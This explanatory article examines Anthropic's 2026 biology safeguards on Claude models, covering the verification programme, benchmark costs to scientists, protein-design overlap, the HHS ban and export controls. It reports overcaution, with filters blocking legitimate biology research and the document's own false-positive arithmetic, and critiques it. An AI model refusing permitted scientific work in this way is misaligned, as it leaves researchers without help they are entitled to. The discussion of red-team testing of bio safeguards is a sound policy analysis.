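The last row describes the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. On August 27, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants. The programme was still invitation-only at the start of September, according to IntuitionLabs. By November researchers could apply, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Participants get safeguards meant for professional research, but all restrictions in other areas still apply.

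Vetting people makes sense because dangerous users are rare. Suppose ten in a million biology requests come from someone dangerous, and a filter catches all ten but wrongly stops 1% of the others. It would stop about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one in a thousand blocked requests would come from someone dangerous. Checking who a scientist is and where she works adds information that her question doesn't contain. But it can't rule out misuse by someone with good credentials, and it favours established institutions over small new companies.

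The 5.2 models, released in November, kept the same basic arrangement, with Fable 5.2 limited in risky areas and Mythos 5.2 available only to vetted organisations. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Models already on sale stayed available. Imprecise filters had mainly inconvenienced people in restricted fields like biology, but with the pause they also delay the next model for everyone else.

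### What the limits cost scientists

Rerouting questions caused an immediate backlash among AI researchers in June, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The complaint was understandable, because Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery and then kept drug researchers from using it for their work. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was being more conservative at first and was working on improvements.

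Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well models carry out scientific research tasks, roughly indicate what a biologist loses by having to use Opus.

| When | Fable model | Opus model | Fable's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2026 | Fable 5: 24.7% | Opus 5: 29.0% | None |
| Early September 2026 | Fable 5.1: 52.6% | Opus 5: 29.0% | 23.6 points |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2: 74.6% | Opus 5.5: 58.7% | 15.9 points |

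By this measure, the restriction held biologists back only a little in August, but a lot from September. Opus then caught up quickly, and by mid-October biologists could use Opus 5.5, which scored higher than the Fable model of early September. If Anthropic keeps improving Opus at that pace, ordinary biologists will still get each advance, but a few months late. The November pause could lengthen the delay.

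These scores cover scientific research in general, and the safeguards affected few of the results. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, less than a point above Fable 5.2. The safeguards could reduce performance much more in a field like virology, where a scientist may find that Opus also refuses requests. Opus models have had safeguards against biological misuse since Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's decision to include Opus models in the verification programme suggests that their filters also interfere with legitimate work.

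Automatic switching also makes research harder to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outsiders tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered any question that a filter stopped in Claude Code. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so testers who didn't search it could credit one model with the other's work. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 got almost the same score on the biology test BixBench3 in October, and one possible reason is that Opus did some of Fable's work. A scientist who repeats an analysis has a similar problem if a different model takes over halfway through.

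A drug company could pass the vetting and still decide not to use Mythos on its unpublished molecules, because Anthropic keeps customers' requests and answers for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores this material with the customer instead. In the meantime, some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

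OpenAI has made a similar compromise. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it offers less restricted models to institutions selected on factors such as their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with good purposes. Scientists who leave Claude because of its filters may therefore run into the same problem elsewhere.

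### Are the limits strict enough?

People who worry about biological weapons have the opposite concern, that the restrictions may leave too much available. Anthropic's protein research gives this concern some support. In August, Anthropic wrote that protein design was dual-use and would stay unavailable in Fable 5. But the same study also used Opus 4.8, whose hit rate across many targets was only about four percentage points below Mythos Preview's.

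By November the overlap was greater. On Anthropic's protein design test, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards removed scored 82.6%, between Mythos 5.1 (79.1%), which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users in September, and Mythos 5.2 (85.1%). Keeping biologists on Opus therefore does little by itself to limit ability in protein design, and any limit depends mainly on how good Opus's safeguards are. Designing a protein that binds is very far from making a weapon, though, and Anthropic may see a larger gap between its models on the tasks that worry it most.

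Limits at one company also don't restrict the rest of the field. Anyone can use the open-source biology models that Anthropic sped up in September, for instance. Releasing the faster versions is reasonable if the main danger comes from a model that can guide an inexperienced person through a whole project, but harder to defend if it comes from the specialised programs themselves.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risks before releasing it. Experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic ran automated tests and an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but had not reached the next risk level in its safety policy, so it kept the same safeguards.

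The exercise with biologists is probably the most informative of these tests because it comes closest to how someone would actually use the model. Automated scores are weaker evidence, for the reasons Ho and Berg gave when they criticised Protocol QA. These scores can also make a model look safer than it is if the questions leave out the kind of help an attacker would need.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic has also run its own tests of its bioweapon filters. The company has reasons to err in either direction, since it loses sales if it blocks too much and could face a catastrophe if it blocks too little. It gave up some business when it launched Fable 5 with biology blocked, so it evidently takes the risk seriously, but that doesn't show it has measured the risk correctly.

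### The health department's ban

The US government has restricted Claude for reasons unrelated to biology. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made Claude available to all its staff, two months after it did the same with ChatGPT, FedScoop reported. HHS includes the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs large biomedical laboratories.

Access lasted about three months. Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. PBS reports that after the talks broke down, President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using the company's products. HHS cut off its employees in early March 2026, and Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reports that the department told them to use alternatives such as ChatGPT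 and Gemini.

NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes an FDA employee as saying the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The agency had evidently begun some work with Claude long before the department-wide launch. Staff could do much of that work with another model, but they would have to rebuild their instructions and retest the results. The ban also left the FDA unable to use Claude while the drug companies it regulates were using the model to draft documents.

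FedScoop described HHS as in a "holding pattern" in March, waiting for government guidance. Anthropic sued over the Defense Department's decision to call it a supply-chain risk, and the Justice Department promised to fight the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). It is unclear whether HHS employees have since regained access. By August other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on the programme for life scientists, so relations had improved in at least one area.

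The ban applied to the department's own staff and systems. A university laboratory with an NIH grant could still buy Claude, and from August it could apply for Anthropic's free seats. The direct harm to public research therefore fell mostly on government scientists, though some universities may have hesitated to build their work around a product their main funder had banned.

### Export controls and foreign laboratories

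The second government restriction came in June, soon after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DIGIT reported that export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. A rule based on nationality also affects American laboratories, because many of their doctoral students and researchers come from abroad.

The government had lifted the controls by the time Claude Science came out on June 30, and Anthropic was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science* (2026) reported on July 3 that access to both models was back. However, only a set of government-approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

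The controls probably did little immediate damage to biology. Fable 5 was blocking almost all biology questions anyway, and Claude Science ran on Opus 4.8, which needed no special access. Their lasting effect has been to make Mythos harder for foreign laboratories to get. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit international partners. Anthropic now describes users of Mythos 5.2 only as "vetted organizations", so it is unclear how many foreign laboratories can get access.

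This matters commercially because several of Anthropic's best-known drug industry customers, including Novo Nordisk, Sanofi and AstraZeneca, are European. If a rule admits only US organisations, their American competitors can use a more capable model for the same work. The companies' American subsidiaries might qualify, but a university in Prague or Lausanne has no such option. Anthropic has shared a restricted model abroad before, when it extended Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

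### How to tell whether the compromise works

The verification programme is meant to give legitimate scientists access to what the filters block, so the most basic measure of its success is how many people it admits. Anthropic announced the "first participants" in August without saying how many there were. It could publish the number of applications and approvals, the typical wait, and the shares from universities, small companies and countries outside the United States. If the programme admits only fifty large American companies, it will help the drug industry, but the filters will still restrict most biologists.

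The 85% reduction in blocked requests doesn't measure how often the filters still stop legitimate research. Suppose they used to stop 900 everyday health questions and 100 professional ones. An 85% reduction would leave 150, which could be 50 everyday questions and all 100 professional ones, so a virologist would notice no improvement. Anthropic could publish separate rates for each field and ask outside biologists to judge a sample of blocked requests from users who agree to share them.

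Independent tests would also have to cover safety. Anthropic's announcement of the 5.1 models mentions outside testing of the cybersecurity safeguards, but its summary of the biology tests names no outside organisation. Outsiders could measure how much more Mythos helps than Opus on harmless tasks that need skills similar to those needed for misuse, and test whether the safeguards hold. They couldn't publish everything, because a detailed account of a weakness would help the people the filters are meant to stop. A government institute or another trusted body could publish its overall judgement and give the details only to Anthropic.

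Several years without a biological attack would be very weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because such attacks were rare before anyone had access to these models. It could also be that few people wanted to misuse Claude, or that making a weapon was still too difficult even with its help.
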